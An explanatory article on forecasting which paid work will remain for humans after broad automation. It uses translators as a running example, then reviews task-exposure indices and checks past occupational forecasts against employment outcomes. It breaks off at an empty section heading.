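# Forecasting what humans will still be paid to do after broad automation

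## What is being forecast

Forecasts of work after automation try to predict *residual work*, the work that someone will still pay a person to do under *broad automation*. Automation is broad when machines can do most or all economically useful tasks, rather than only a few kinds, such as weaving or arithmetic. Economists, statistical agencies and AI researchers have made these forecasts for single occupations and for whole economies, using very different kinds of evidence.

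Translation is a good occupation to begin with because capable machines reached it early. In 2025 the United States had about 73,900 jobs for translators, who work on written text, and interpreters, who work on speech or sign language. Their median wage was $60,170 a year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics page *Interpreters and Translators*. Google Translate handles about a trillion words a month, according to Colliander (2026), *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden*, an article on the Swedish business site Realtid. At 2,500 words per working day, or about 50,000 a month, that volume would occupy roughly 20 million full-time translators. Much of it must be text that nobody would have hired a translator for, so the volume of machine translation is a poor measure of how much paid work has gone.

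Forecasting whether anyone will pay a translator after broad automation requires knowing whether machines can do the whole job, including the parts other than translating, and what their work costs compared with a person's. It also requires a rough idea of how much more translation customers will buy when it gets cheap, and a guess about whether some readers, patients or courts will insist on a person, how many people will want that work, and what pay they will accept.

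### Four predictions in one question

The question "Will AI replace translators?" runs together four predictions:

1. A machine can do the task.
2. Firms will use the machine for it.
3. Employment in the occupation will fall.
4. The wage in the occupation will fall.

Firms leave many capable machines unused because a person costs less. Daniel Susskind, an economist who writes on technology and work, gives the example of robots that fold laundry more productively than a human cleaner but cost so much that hiring the cleaner still makes sense. Translation has a further obstacle because a client who cannot read the target language cannot judge the result. Experts in Colliander's article warn that the more natural machine text sounds, the harder it becomes to find the errors that matter.

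How the use of a technology affects employment depends on demand. Suppose software lets a translator finish twice as many words in an hour. If customers buy the same number of words, the work takes half as many hours. If lower prices lead them to buy twice as many, hours stay the same, and if they buy three times as many, hours rise by half. Pay also depends on how many people are able and willing to do the remaining work.

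The four can diverge for a while, as they have in China's translation industry. *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* (樊, 2026), a newspaper article on whether AI is taking translators' livelihoods, reports a talk by Peng Tianyang, head of the graduate school of translation at Beijing International Studies University. Citing a 2026 industry report, Peng said that firms in China deliver nearly 30 per cent of translation tasks by technology alone and about 40 per cent by post-editing, in which a person corrects machine output. Yet about 6.87 million people work in translation there, and their number is growing by 0.9 per cent a year. The value of the industry's output fell in 2025, although Peng pointed out that the statistics leave out technology companies that sell AI translation, so some of the revenue may have moved to them. The head count also does not capture hours or rates per word, which may have changed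 a good deal.

Some effects fall outside all four predictions. In *Interpreters Are Suffering Worse Working Conditions as Employers Integrate AI*, the journalist Gabriel Thompson (2026) reported that AI had not replaced the interpreters at LanguageLine Solutions, an American interpreting company, but that they described heavier workloads, erratic schedules and burnout.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

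A forecast about translators needs a unit smaller than the job. Economists treat a job as a bundle of tasks, which are units of work such as drafting a letter. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist, who reads X-rays but also consults with patients, coordinates with other physicians, manages staff and documents findings. A machine that reads X-rays takes over one of these tasks, and the effect on the job depends on the tasks that remain.

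Much of the research takes its tasks from O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a free database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. It covers 923 occupations and contains more than 19,000 task statements. Each statement is linked to one or more of about 2,000 detailed work activities, which are grouped into 325 intermediate activities and then 41 general ones. Researchers can use these links to compare the work people do in otherwise unrelated occupations.

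O*NET OnLine's *Interpreters and Translators* lists 17 tasks, only a handful of which consist of turning one language into another. Others include compiling terminology, checking that technical terms stay consistent, conferring with authors about meaning, agreeing fees with clients, training other translators, keeping information confidential, travelling with tourists, and explaining to pupils, parents and teachers what an educational interpreter does. The list covers both a sign language interpreter in a school and a freelance translator of software manuals, who may have few daily tasks in common, so any figure for the occupation averages over quite different jobs. Researchers score such tasks one by one to estimate an occupation's exposure, which is the share of its tasks that a technology could do or speed up, not the probability of losing the job.

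In the task framework, firms assign each task to people or machines according to what each can do and what each costs. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes tasks as moving from labour to capital when AI improves or machines get cheaper. New tasks can also open up for people, as app development and drone piloting did. So even a carefully scored list of today's tasks covers only the ones people might lose and omits new ones they might gain.

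The bundles can change too. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) treats the boundaries of a job as a compromise between the gains from dividing work finely and the cost of putting the pieces back together. It cites Gans, who argues that AI can lead firms to regroup tasks without fully automating any of them, because it changes the cost of carrying context from one task to the next. It also cites Garicano, Li and Wu, who distinguish weak bundles from strong ones. AI can take one component out of a weak bundle and leave a narrower human job, while a strong bundle tends to stay whole. A commercial translator who receives a file and sends a file back seems to have a weak bundle, since the drafting is easy to separate. An interpreter in a hospital consultation listens, translates, notices a misunderstanding and repairs it within the same few seconds, so the translating is hard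 to separate from the rest. But a strong bundle protects the worker only while machines fail at some part of it, because a machine that can do every task can take over the whole bundle.

### Four reasons why someone might still pay a person

Under broad automation, a person might still find paid work for any of four reasons: machines cannot do the task, using people costs less than using machines, buyers want a person, or people believe the task requires one.

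For a long time, forecasters based their predictions mainly on what machines could not do. Economists set apart "non-routine" tasks, those whose rules nobody could write down for a programmer, and medical diagnosis was a standard example. Autor and Thompson explain that this distinction stopped marking the limits of machines because systems that learn from examples pick up unwritten rules.

By late 2026, machines can do many more of the tasks people are paid for. OpenAI released a model in September that, according to its announcement, *GPT‑6 Astra*, can operate a computer to fill in online forms and update customer records. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026) tested models on knowledge-work tasks from 44 occupations, based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. In updated results, graders rated the best model's work as good as or better than the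 human expert's in roughly 74 per cent of comparisons.

Whole projects are harder for AI than single tasks. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* presents results from the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI systems on complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with what a paid professional delivered, and the index is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 464* that this share rose from 2.5 per cent in October 2025 to 16.1 per cent in July 2026. Anthropic's Fable 5 led in July, when GPT-6 Astra had not yet appeared.

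Machines still fail at most whole projects of this kind, but the share they complete grew more than sixfold in nine months. The Bureau of Labor Statistics writes that computers cannot yet produce work comparable to a human translator's in most cases. Even if that is true today, a forecaster would be unwise to base a forecast for 2040 on it.

The extreme case is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Susskind defines as machines that can perform all economically useful tasks more productively than people. OpenAI's definition, quoted in TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*, is "outperforming humans at most economically valuable work". Under OpenAI's definition, a sizeable share of work may still go to people simply because machines do it badly. Under Susskind's, any work left for people must exist for some other reason, which makes his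 definition the cleaner test of those other reasons, whether or not anyone expects such machines soon. Autor and Thompson's "transformative AI" matches or exceeds people across all cognitive tasks, which leaves open what happens to physical work such as plumbing.

Susskind groups the reasons that survive even AGI under three limits to automation:

- A *general equilibrium limit* arises because it would waste a resource to leave people idle, even if machines do everything better. People keep the tasks in which they have a comparative advantage, meaning those where using a person instead of a machine gives up least. If the same computing capacity could translate menus or design medicines, its owners might do better to leave the menus to people.
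- A *preference limit* arises where buyers value the fact that a person did the work. Chess programs have long beaten every human player, and audiences still watch people play.
- A *moral limit* arises where people believe that a human being ought to do the task, however well a machine would do it. Sentencing a defendant is a common example.

The last two are hard to separate in practice, as Susskind acknowledges. A patient who wants a human interpreter in the room for a cancer diagnosis may simply prefer one, or may think that anything else would be wrong. Legal requirements do not fit neatly into either category. Most US states require certification for court interpreters, which might reflect a view about who should speak for a defendant, or might equally be a test of proficiency that a machine could one day pass.

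### How many jobs, and at what pay

A good reason to pay people for a job doesn't determine how many will be employed or how much they will earn. Autor and Thompson compare accounting clerks and inventory clerks, who 40 years ago both did routine office work of the kind that computers were about to take over. Since then, accounting clerks' wages have risen by 39 per cent while their employment has fallen by 32 per cent. Inventory clerks' wages have fallen by 13 per cent while their employment has grown by 175 per cent.

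Their explanation depends on which tasks were automated. Accounting software removed filing and basic arithmetic and left the difficult reconciliations, so fewer people qualified for the job and those who did earned more. Scanners and inventory systems removed tracking and pricing, which had needed training, and left mostly counting and stocking, which many more people could do. Neil Thompson gave MIT Sloan a similar account of taxi drivers, whose knowledge of local streets lost its value when GPS arrived. The result was "lower wages, but many more drivers".

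The two clerks are a hand-picked pair, and online retail was expanding warehouse work over the same years, so demand probably explains some of the growth in inventory jobs. Autor and Thompson studied 303 US occupations between 1980 and 2018, measuring expertise by how specialised the vocabulary of each task description was. Where an occupation's expertise requirements rose by one standard deviation, wages rose by 18 per cent and employment tended to fall. Their 2025 paper *Expertise* sets out the model behind this. Apart from this effect, occupations that lose tasks tend to lose both jobs and pay.

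The framework allows two outcomes for translators. If drafting was the expert part of the job, post-editing opens it to people with less training, and pay should fall as they enter. If the expert part was legal or medical judgement and the drafting was routine, the occupation should become smaller and better paid. Peng sees signs of the second outcome in China, where employers increasingly ask for higher degrees and a second specialism. The changes in American figures are too small to show which is happening there. O*NET OnLine gives 75,300 jobs and median pay of $59,440 for 2024, and the Bureau gives 73,900 jobs and $60,170 for 2025, a pay rise of about 1 per cent before inflation.

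All this concerns partial automation, in which machines cannot do some tasks. Autor and Thompson also consider a scenario in which human labour loses its scarcity value altogether. Beachfront property and social status would still be scarce, but labour would not, and most people would have nothing to sell. Labour now receives roughly 60 per cent of value added in industrialised economies. Susskind's limits do not rule this scenario out because, as he stresses, some tasks can remain for people without paying enough to live on. A forecast that people will still translate in 2050 could come true with a few thousand well-paid specialists in courts and publishing houses, or with millions of people who correct machine drafts for very little pay.

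## How task exposure indices are built

To build an exposure index, researchers collect judgements about which tasks a machine can do or speed up, then use a set of weights to combine them into a score for each occupation. They have taken these judgements from engineers, patents, crowdworkers, language models and the logs of AI companies, and the resulting rankings are rather different.

### The 47 per cent

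Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013) estimated that 47 per cent of US employment was in occupations at high risk of computerisation, which is the best-known figure in the field and one of the oldest. They and a group of machine learning researchers started by labelling by hand the 70 occupations they felt surest about. They gave an occupation a 1 if they thought state-of-the-art equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 otherwise.

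To extend the labels to 702 occupations, Frey and Osborne identified three "engineering bottlenecks", the kinds of work they expected to stay hard to automate for the next decade or two. Perception and manipulation covers handling irregular objects in cluttered places, creative intelligence covers coming up with ideas people find new and valuable, and social intelligence covers negotiating, persuading and caring. They used nine O\*NET variables as proxies for the bottlenecks, including finger dexterity, cramped work space, originality, negotiation and persuasion.

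A statistical classifier then learned from the 70 labelled occupations how the nine variables relate to the labels. For each occupation, it computes a number *f* and converts it into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−f), so an *f* of zero means even odds. Frey and Osborne checked the classifier by training it on half of the labelled occupations and predicting the other half, repeating this 100 times. It scored 0.894 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The check shows that the labels followed a consistent pattern, but it can't show that they were right because Frey and Osborne could test the classifier only against their own labels.

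The headline figure of 47 per cent is the share of employment in occupations with an automation probability above 0.7, so it depends on that cut-off. Occupations between 0.3 and 0.7 held 19 per cent of employment, and the rest held 33 per cent. Frey and Osborne described the high-risk jobs as potentially automatable over "perhaps a decade or two", but they declined to forecast how the mix of occupations would change, so the 47 per cent is not an estimate of jobs lost.

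Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn replied in 2016 that people with the same job title do different tasks. They used an OECD survey in which workers reported their own tasks, related those tasks to Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities, and computed a new probability for each worker. Only about 9 per cent of jobs across 21 OECD countries came out above 70 per cent. The two teams had much the same view of what machines can do. The estimate fell because most workers, even in occupations that look automatable, spend some of their time on tasks such as dealing with people face to face, which puts them below the cut-off.

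### Patents, abilities and a rubric

Michael Webb's index, which first circulated in 2019, uses patents instead of expert judgement. Webb matched verb–noun pairs in patent text, such as "diagnose disease", with those in occupations' task descriptions, separately for AI, software and robots. An occupation scores high on AI if many AI patents describe what its workers do. According to Schaal's *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025), Webb found that AI, unlike earlier automation, is aimed mainly at high-skilled tasks. But patents show what inventors thought worth protecting, and many patented inventions never work or never sell.

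Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans based their index on abilities instead of tasks. They asked crowdworkers how closely AI applications, such as image recognition, relate to the abilities that O\*NET lists for each occupation, such as written comprehension or manual dexterity. An occupation's score depends on which abilities it needs and how important each one is to the work. Two jobs that need the same abilities therefore get similar scores, even if their tasks are very different.

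Most later work builds on the index in *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), which appeared a few months after ChatGPT. The paper defines a task as exposed if a language model could cut the time it takes by at least half without loss of quality. A task scores 1 if the model alone is enough, 0.5 if additional software would first have to be built around it, and 0 otherwise. Human annotators, including the researchers, applied this rubric mostly to O\*NET's detailed work activities, and GPT-4 applied a similar one to every task. The human and GPT-4 ratings matched about two-thirds of the time.

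Activities are a crude unit for measuring exposure. For example, the O\*NET activity "executing financial transactions" covers both a casino cashier cashing cheques at a window and an online merchant emailing a confirmation. Eloundou and colleagues also admit that their annotators knew language models well but knew little about most occupations.

Eloundou and colleagues estimated that 80 per cent of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed and that 19 per cent had at least half. Their rubric measures time saved and does not distinguish tools that help workers from tools that replace them. Eloundou and colleagues also did not predict when firms would adopt either kind.

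A made-up translator shows the arithmetic. Say she spends 40 per cent of her time drafting, 30 per cent keeping terms consistent across a client's documents, 20 per cent interpreting on site visits and 10 per cent answering routine email. Raters give drafting a 1, terminology a 0.5 because it needs extra software, site visits a 0 and email a 1. Her exposure is the sum of each share times its rating:

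0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.65

If the terminology software doesn't exist yet and the raters give it no weight, the translator's exposure drops to 0.50. If they give it full weight, her exposure rises to 0.80. Eloundou and colleagues report both versions as lower and upper bounds. Across the economy, about 15 per cent of all tasks are exposed to a language model alone, and between 47 and 56 per cent are exposed once the additional software exists. Under Frey and Osborne's labelling rule, the same translator would get a 0, because no machine could do the site visits.

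### Scores from chat logs

More recent indices add evidence of how people actually use AI. In *Working with AI* (2025), Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues at Microsoft studied 200,000 Bing Copilot conversations from January to September 2024. They had a language model match each conversation to O\*NET's intermediate work activities, once for what the user was trying to do and once for what the AI did. When someone asks how to repair a boiler, for example, the user's activity is repairing equipment and the AI's is explaining technical details.

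An activity counts towards an occupation's "applicability score" only if it makes up at least 0.05 per cent of Copilot use. It then adds the product of three numbers:

- the share of conversations in which the AI completed the task,
- the share in which it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity,
- the activity's weight in the occupation.

An activity that makes up a fifth of a job, with a completion rate of 80 per cent and adequate scope in half of conversations, adds 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.08 to the job's score. The final score is the average of one score for the user's side and one for the AI's side. Tomlinson and colleagues set the threshold for counting an activity as covered at 0.05 per cent so that few occupations would have all or none of their activities covered. The scores are therefore useful for ranking occupations, but a score of 0.3 does not mean 30 per cent of a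 job. The matching is also loose. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between the language model and human annotators was 0.40, and agreement among the annotators was only 0.51.

Anthropic's *Labor market impacts* (March 2026) combines ratings with data on how people use the company's Claude models. Its measure, "observed exposure," includes the tasks that Eloundou and colleagues rated as feasible and that appear often enough in work-related use of Claude. Automated use counts in full, and use in which a person works with the model counts half. Suppose only two of the translator's tasks appear in the logs, drafting as assistance and email as automation. Her observed exposure is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.30, less than half of the theoretical 0.65.

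The difference between rated and observed exposure is often larger for real occupations. In computer and mathematical jobs, 94 per cent of tasks were rated as within reach of a language model, but observed exposure was 33 per cent. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75 per cent. Thirty per cent of workers, including cooks, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics, had zero observed exposure because their tasks appeared too rarely in Claude's traffic.

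Not all of the gap is work that AI has yet to reach. Because assistance counts half, an occupation whose workers used Claude for every task, but only as an assistant, would score 50 per cent. Some of the gap reflects law or missing software. For example, the ratings treat authorising drug refills as fully feasible, but Anthropic has not seen Claude doing it. Some of the gap must also come from people using other companies' models.

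### How far the indices agree

In 2026 the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, compared seven leading measures and found that they agree least about the most exposed occupations (Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, 2026, *Measuring AI's Economic Reach*), which are the ones that headlines and retraining programmes focus on. The seven measures are also not fully independent. Two come from Eloundou's team, two from a team led by Andrea Eisfeldt, and the other three are Felten's, Webb's and Microsoft's (dataset described in Adhikari, 2026, *AI Exposure vs. Realized AI Usage*).

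Measures made for generative AI agree fairly well with each other. Microsoft's scores correlate at 0.73 with those of Eloundou and colleagues. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.64 between Eloundou's scores and Anthropic's observed exposure across 756 occupations. Some of that correlation is expected because Anthropic uses Eloundou's ratings as a filter. Older and newer measures agree much less. Webb's patent scores correlate at only 0.31 with Felten's, according to Schaal. He thinks the weak correlation between older and newer indices casts doubt on the whole research area.

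Much of the agreement between exposure indices may reflect little more than the fact that AI works on information. When *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026) broke 11 indices down into their common components, one component, which the author interprets as AI's general relevance to cognitive work, accounted for 62 per cent of the variation. Two indices can agree that lawyers are more exposed than roofers and still disagree about whether lawyers are more exposed than accountants.

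The correlation between exposure and pay has changed from negative to positive in newer indices. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* compares five measures. Frey and Osborne's scores are higher for low-paid occupations, while the scores aimed at AI are higher for well-paid ones, with wage correlations of 0.27 to 0.54. Tomlinson and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.13 and suggest that earlier work may have overstated the link partly because it weighted small and large occupations equally.

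Adhikari also compared the measures with actual use of Claude in 586 occupations. The measures rank the occupations roughly by how much they use it, with rank correlations between 0.49 and 0.64, but none explains more than 13 per cent of the variation in use. Programmers use Claude far more than their scores imply, and payroll clerks and legal secretaries far less. Adhikari attributes the low use to rigid office systems and compliance rules, which is plausible, though a preference for another chatbot would look the same in the Claude logs.

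### Weights, users and raters

Measuring how much of a job is exposed requires knowing how long each task takes, which O\*NET does not record. Eloundou and colleagues instead gave the tasks that O\*NET calls "core" twice the weight of the "supplemental" ones. If drafting and terminology were the translator's core tasks, her score would rise from 0.65 to 0.67, which hardly matters. The weighting matters more for other jobs, and Eloundou and colleagues concede that it produces oddities such as a fairly high score for barbers.

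In *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) built finer weights from a survey that asks workers how often they perform each task. They convert "daily" into 260 times a year and "hourly or more" into 2,080, and assume that every occurrence takes equally long. Under that assumption, a translator who answers an email every hour and drafts one document a day appears to do eight times as much work on email as on drafting. Bouquet and Sheffi acknowledge that their method may give too little weight to rare, long tasks, and they tested other assumptions about duration. With their weights, tasks exposed to software built on language models account for 42 per cent of employment but 52 per cent of the wage bill. Either figure could be reported as "the exposed share of the economy".

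Logs have a different weakness because each company sees only its own customers. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, note that computer and mathematical occupations make up 3.4 per cent of US employment but produce 32 per cent of consumer conversations with Claude and 52 per cent of conversations through its enterprise channel. Food preparation workers are 8.8 per cent of employment and produce 0.7 per cent of conversations. Yin and Ogut rebuilt an Anthropic-style score ten times, changing only the logs. Even consumer and enterprise logs from the same company gave estimates of opposite sign for the effect on employment. They also calculated that a hypothetical $10 billion retraining fund allocated by a log-based ranking would send 39 per cent of its money to occupations that drop off the exposed list once the scores are adjusted to match the actual workforce.

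Scores also depend on the rater, which is now usually a language model. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* cites work by Michelle Yin, Hoa Vu and Claudia Persico, who found that scores vary substantially with the model that produces them. Schaal, however, found correlations above 0.8 between reasoning models. Both findings can be right, because two models can rank a thousand occupations similarly and still disagree about the overall level of exposure or about a particular job. Disagreement about a particular job matters more to a careers adviser with a single client.

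### Testing models on the tasks themselves

All these scores are based on guesses about what a model could do or on records of what people have used it for. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) at MIT FutureTech, a research group, tested models on the work instead. They used GPT-4 to pick out the O\*NET tasks on which a language model might save at least 10 per cent of the time, turned each task into two concrete assignments, and gave each assignment to five models from a pool of more than 40. People with experience of the job then graded the output from 1 to 9, where 7 means a manager would accept it without edits as minimally sufficient.

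Across more than 17,000 evaluations, about 60 per cent of responses reached that standard. For a task that takes a person an hour, the team's fitted curves give a success rate of about 63 per cent at the minimal standard, but only about 28 per cent if the work has to be of superior quality. A task ten times as long lowers the success rate by only about 8 percentage points. On tasks of three to four hours, the success rate rose from about 50 per cent in the second quarter of 2024 to about 65 per cent in the third quarter of 2025.

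If that trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect models to complete most text-based tasks with 80 to 95 per cent success by 2029, at the minimal standard. They call this an upper bound because progress might slow, but the newest models in their sample date from 2025, and considerably stronger ones have come out since.

A graded output is better evidence than a rating, because a rater may call a task fully exposed when the model fails at it four times in ten. But the tests are not fully independent of the ratings, since GPT-4's judgement determined which tasks were included. They also cover only part of each job. The highest success rate, 73 per cent, was in installation, maintenance and repair, and the lowest, 47 per cent, was in legal work. This does not show that mechanics are more replaceable than lawyers, because the tests covered only the mechanics' written work and not the repairs.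 A success rate is informative about a job only when combined with the share of working time that the tested tasks take up. Even then, adding up tasks may mislead if one failure spoils the rest, which may be part of the reason AI systems still fail at most of the whole freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

### What a low score means

Each index leaves a different set of jobs looking safe.

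| Index | Work that tends to score low |
|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Work that needs dexterity, originality or persuasion, such as surgery or fashion design |
| Webb (AI patents) | Less skilled tasks |
| Felten, Raj and Seamans | Jobs with more dull, dirty or dangerous conditions |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Jobs that need little preparation, and jobs that rely on science or critical thinking |
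| Tomlinson and colleagues | Forestry, grounds maintenance, nursing assistance |
| Anthropic | Jobs that rarely appear in Claude's logs, such as cook or bartender |

The entry for Felten's index comes from *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), which compares 754 occupations and finds the same pattern for a language-model index. Low-scoring jobs are often ones that people would like a machine to take over, and robots may yet do so. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) scores occupations by what robots could do and finds that these scores correlate negatively with the language-model indices, so jobs that look safe from chatbots tend to look exposed to robots. Under broad automation both kinds of machine would be available, so a low score on either kind of index would not mean that a job is safe.

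Lists of safe jobs also go out of date quickly. Frey and Osborne used the public relations specialist as their example of a job that social intelligence would protect. Eleven years later, media and communication workers, a group that includes public relations specialists, had the highest AI applicability score in Microsoft's Copilot data. Critical thinking and science skills were associated with low exposure in early 2023, but mathematicians were among the highest scorers in the same Copilot data.

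Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga rate each task separately for how much reasoning it needs, what physical abilities it takes, and whether laws or professional rules prevent AI from doing it, to identify why a task is out of reach. They estimate that 40.2 per cent of US labour time, weighted by its economic value, goes to tasks that current AI can handle with no physical or regulatory obstacle. Another 19.6 per cent goes to tasks it could handle if not for professional standards, statutes or a requirement for human moral agency, the last of which accounts for only 0.1 per cent. Separate ratings are much more informative than a single score, because robots could remove a physical obstacle without any change in the law. But the ratings describe the present, and today's rules may not last once machines are clearly better than people at the work.

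If machines can do every task, every task rates a 1 and every occupation scores 1.0 on an exposure index, so the index no longer distinguishes a priest from a payroll clerk. It also doesn't measure the remaining reasons for paying a person, such as cost, taste or moral conviction.

Eloundou and colleagues came close to including one of these reasons. Their rubric counts quality as unchanged only if the person who receives the work "would not notice or care" that a language model had helped. Applied strictly, it would give a condolence letter a 0 if the bereaved minded who wrote it, even though a model could write a good one. The human raters and GPT-4 also tended to have trouble rating counselling and other work that seems to call for human judgement or empathy. Zeros like these could well persist as machines improve, but the published scores do not distinguish them from zeros for tasks that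 need a better robot.

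## Past occupational forecasts compared with outcomes

Exposure scores for current AI are too recent to check against a decade of employment figures, but several older forecasts can be checked. In 2007 the economist Alan Blinder scored occupations by how easily they could be offshored (moved to other countries), and in 2013 Frey and Osborne scored them by how easily they could be computerised. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has projected employment by occupation for decades.

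Forecasters can misjudge what machines will be able to do and when, or they can be right about the machines and wrong about how employers and customers will respond. A forecast that overestimated the machines may still come true as they improve, but improvement may never be enough if the forecast overestimated their effect on jobs.

### Frey and Osborne's scores

Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent was not an estimate of jobs lost. But Coelli and Borland (2019) point out in *Behind the headline number* that Frey and Osborne offered their probabilities as a rough timeline, with computers likely to replace people in high-probability occupations "relatively soon". A fair test is therefore whether employment grew more slowly in those occupations than in low-probability ones.

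Coelli and Borland compared automation-risk scores with employment growth in 701 US occupations from 2013 to 2018, giving larger occupations more weight. Employment grew by about 7.4 per cent in the high-risk occupations and 10.9 per cent in the others, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The link became statistically clear when they used the full range of probabilities instead of the 0.7 cut-off, but the scores explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in growth.

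Since 2003, economists have used a classification that separates routine from non-routine work and manual from cognitive work. Adding it to the analysis cut the estimated effect of Frey and Osborne's scores by more than half, and the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. Routine cognitive jobs, such as cashier and file clerk, had grown by about 1 per cent, while the other three groups had grown by 11 or 12 per cent. Frey and Osborne had put 81 per cent of routine cognitive employment at high risk, so their scores had some success mainly because they overlapped with the existing classification.

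Coelli and Borland trace part of the weakness to the 70 occupations that Frey and Osborne labelled by hand. They labelled accountants fully automatable, although O\*NET's list of accountants' tasks includes interviewing workers and advising managers. Occupations that need more dexterity also tended to get higher risk scores, although Frey and Osborne's own theory treats dexterity as an obstacle to automation. Between 2013 and 2018, the jobs that needed the least dexterity and the least work in cramped spaces grew about 6 percentage points less than those with middling requirements, as the theory would predict.

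Atalay, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, found in *How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections?* (2020) that the scores performed better, explaining 18.5 per cent of the variation in occupations' growth between 2010 and 2019. The Bureau's projections explained 25.6 per cent, and the two together explained about a third. The longer period does not account for the better result, because Coelli and Borland also tested the scores over 2010 to 2018 and found that they explained only 1 per cent. Atalay seems to have used broader groups, such as all textile, apparel and furnishings workers, and random swings in small occupations tend to cancel out within a group. The scores may therefore be a fair guide to which parts of the economy will shrink, but a poor guide to the prospects of a particular job.

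*Oops* (2022), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, compared the risk scores with job changes from 2013 to the end of 2021. The correlation between high scores and job losses was 0.26, so the scores accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in job changes. ITIF also noted that jobs for insurance underwriters, near the top of the risk ranking, grew by 16.4 per cent, while jobs for recreational therapists, at the bottom, fell by 8.9 per cent. Two occupations out of more than 600 are weak evidence, and the article's title wrongly treats the 47 per cent as a forecast of job losses.

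In the most recent test, Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) followed 70 occupations from 2019 to 2024 in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. On average, employment fell by 3 per cent in high-risk occupations and by 6 per cent in moderate-risk ones, and rose by 8 per cent in low-risk ones. Employment fell by 51 per cent among telemarketers and by 47 per cent among switchboard operators, much as Frey and Osborne would have expected.

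These averages give small and large occupations equal weight. Among the high-risk occupations, employment of fashion and other models grew by 131 per cent, and without them the high-risk average would be about −6 per cent, the same as the moderate-risk one. The 70 occupations are also an unusual sample, because Broady and colleagues started from the jobs with the highest and lowest scores on Microsoft's Copilot index. Jobs fell in 21 of the 36 high-risk occupations and in half of the low-risk ones. The period includes the pandemic, which affected many of these jobs for reasons unrelated to automation.

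Scholl and Hanson (2019), in *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, measured how far jobs had actually been automated, using 1,505 expert reports from 1999 to 2019 on 832 kinds of job. The jobs that experts judged vulnerable to future automation did tend to be more automated already. But increases in a job's automation predicted neither lower pay nor lower employment. In *Automation*, a summary on the blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson adds that the best predictor of automation was whether equipment sets the pace of the work, which is typical of older, mechanical automation. He also warns that the experts' standards may have drifted. If a job that counted as highly automated in 1999 seemed only moderately automated by 2019, the reports would understate the increase.

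### Jobs that could move abroad

Blinder estimated that between 22 and 29 per cent of US jobs were potentially offshorable. He scored occupations from 0 to 100 based on whether the work had to be done in a particular place and whether doing it from a distance would make it worse. Like Frey and Osborne, he judged what was technically possible.

Ozimek (2019), in *Overboard on Offshore Fears*, matched Blinder's offshorability scores to census survey data for 414 occupations and found no relationship with job growth over the following decade. The result held whether or not he weighted occupations by size, and when he excluded jobs that Blinder had considered impossible to offshore. But the share of people working from home had risen most in the occupations that Blinder ranked as easiest to offshore. Blinder seems to have been right that these jobs could be done remotely but wrong about where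 firms would hire people to do them. Some of Ozimek's other evidence came from Upwork, a website for hiring remote freelancers that benefits from the growth of remote work, but his test of Blinder's scores used public data.

A null result across 414 occupations doesn't rule out large effects in a few. Programmers and call-centre workers both ranked high for offshoring. Michael Handel reports in a 2022 article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics that the number of programmers fell by 41 per cent between 2008 and 2018. The Bureau projected a further decline from 2019 to 2029 and attributed it mostly to offshoring, which may also explain part of the earlier fall. Some programmers may have become software developers, a fast-growing occupation, so not all of the lost programming jobs necessarily went abroad. The number of customer service representatives rose by 32 per cent between 2008 and 2018,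 even though many of their jobs also went abroad.

### Occupations named as doomed

Handel also collected the 28 occupations that four widely read works on automation used as examples of jobs in danger, including truck drivers, fast food workers, surgeons and paralegals. Earlier waves of computing had probably had little effect on 11 of them. Employment in those 11, excluding radiologists, whom the Bureau does not count separately, grew by 13.9 per cent between 2008 and 2018, twice as fast as employment overall. Employment in the other 17, which software and the internet had already changed, grew by only 2.7 per cent.

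Fast food is an example of how the predictions went wrong. In 2012 a San Francisco company showed a machine that could reportedly make 350 hamburgers an hour and pay for itself within a year. Some commentators expected such machines to cut fast food employment by a quarter to a half by around 2030. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted nearly 30 per cent more fast food and counter workers in 2018 than in 2008.

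Meanwhile, less discussed jobs suffered large losses. The 30 occupations that lost the most jobs between 1999 and 2018 shrank by 61 per cent in total, with data entry keyers, telemarketers and programmers at the top of the list. Handel attributes most of the big declines to older technologies, trade and offshoring. Word processors and typists, for example, were still losing jobs to the personal computer decades after it appeared.

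Handel's article compares the warnings partly with outcomes and partly with another forecast, the Bureau's own projections to 2029. He returns to the comparison with official projections in *Reassessing the impact of artificial intelligence on employment* (2026). That comparison is useful only to the extent that the Bureau's projections have been accurate.

### The Bureau's own record

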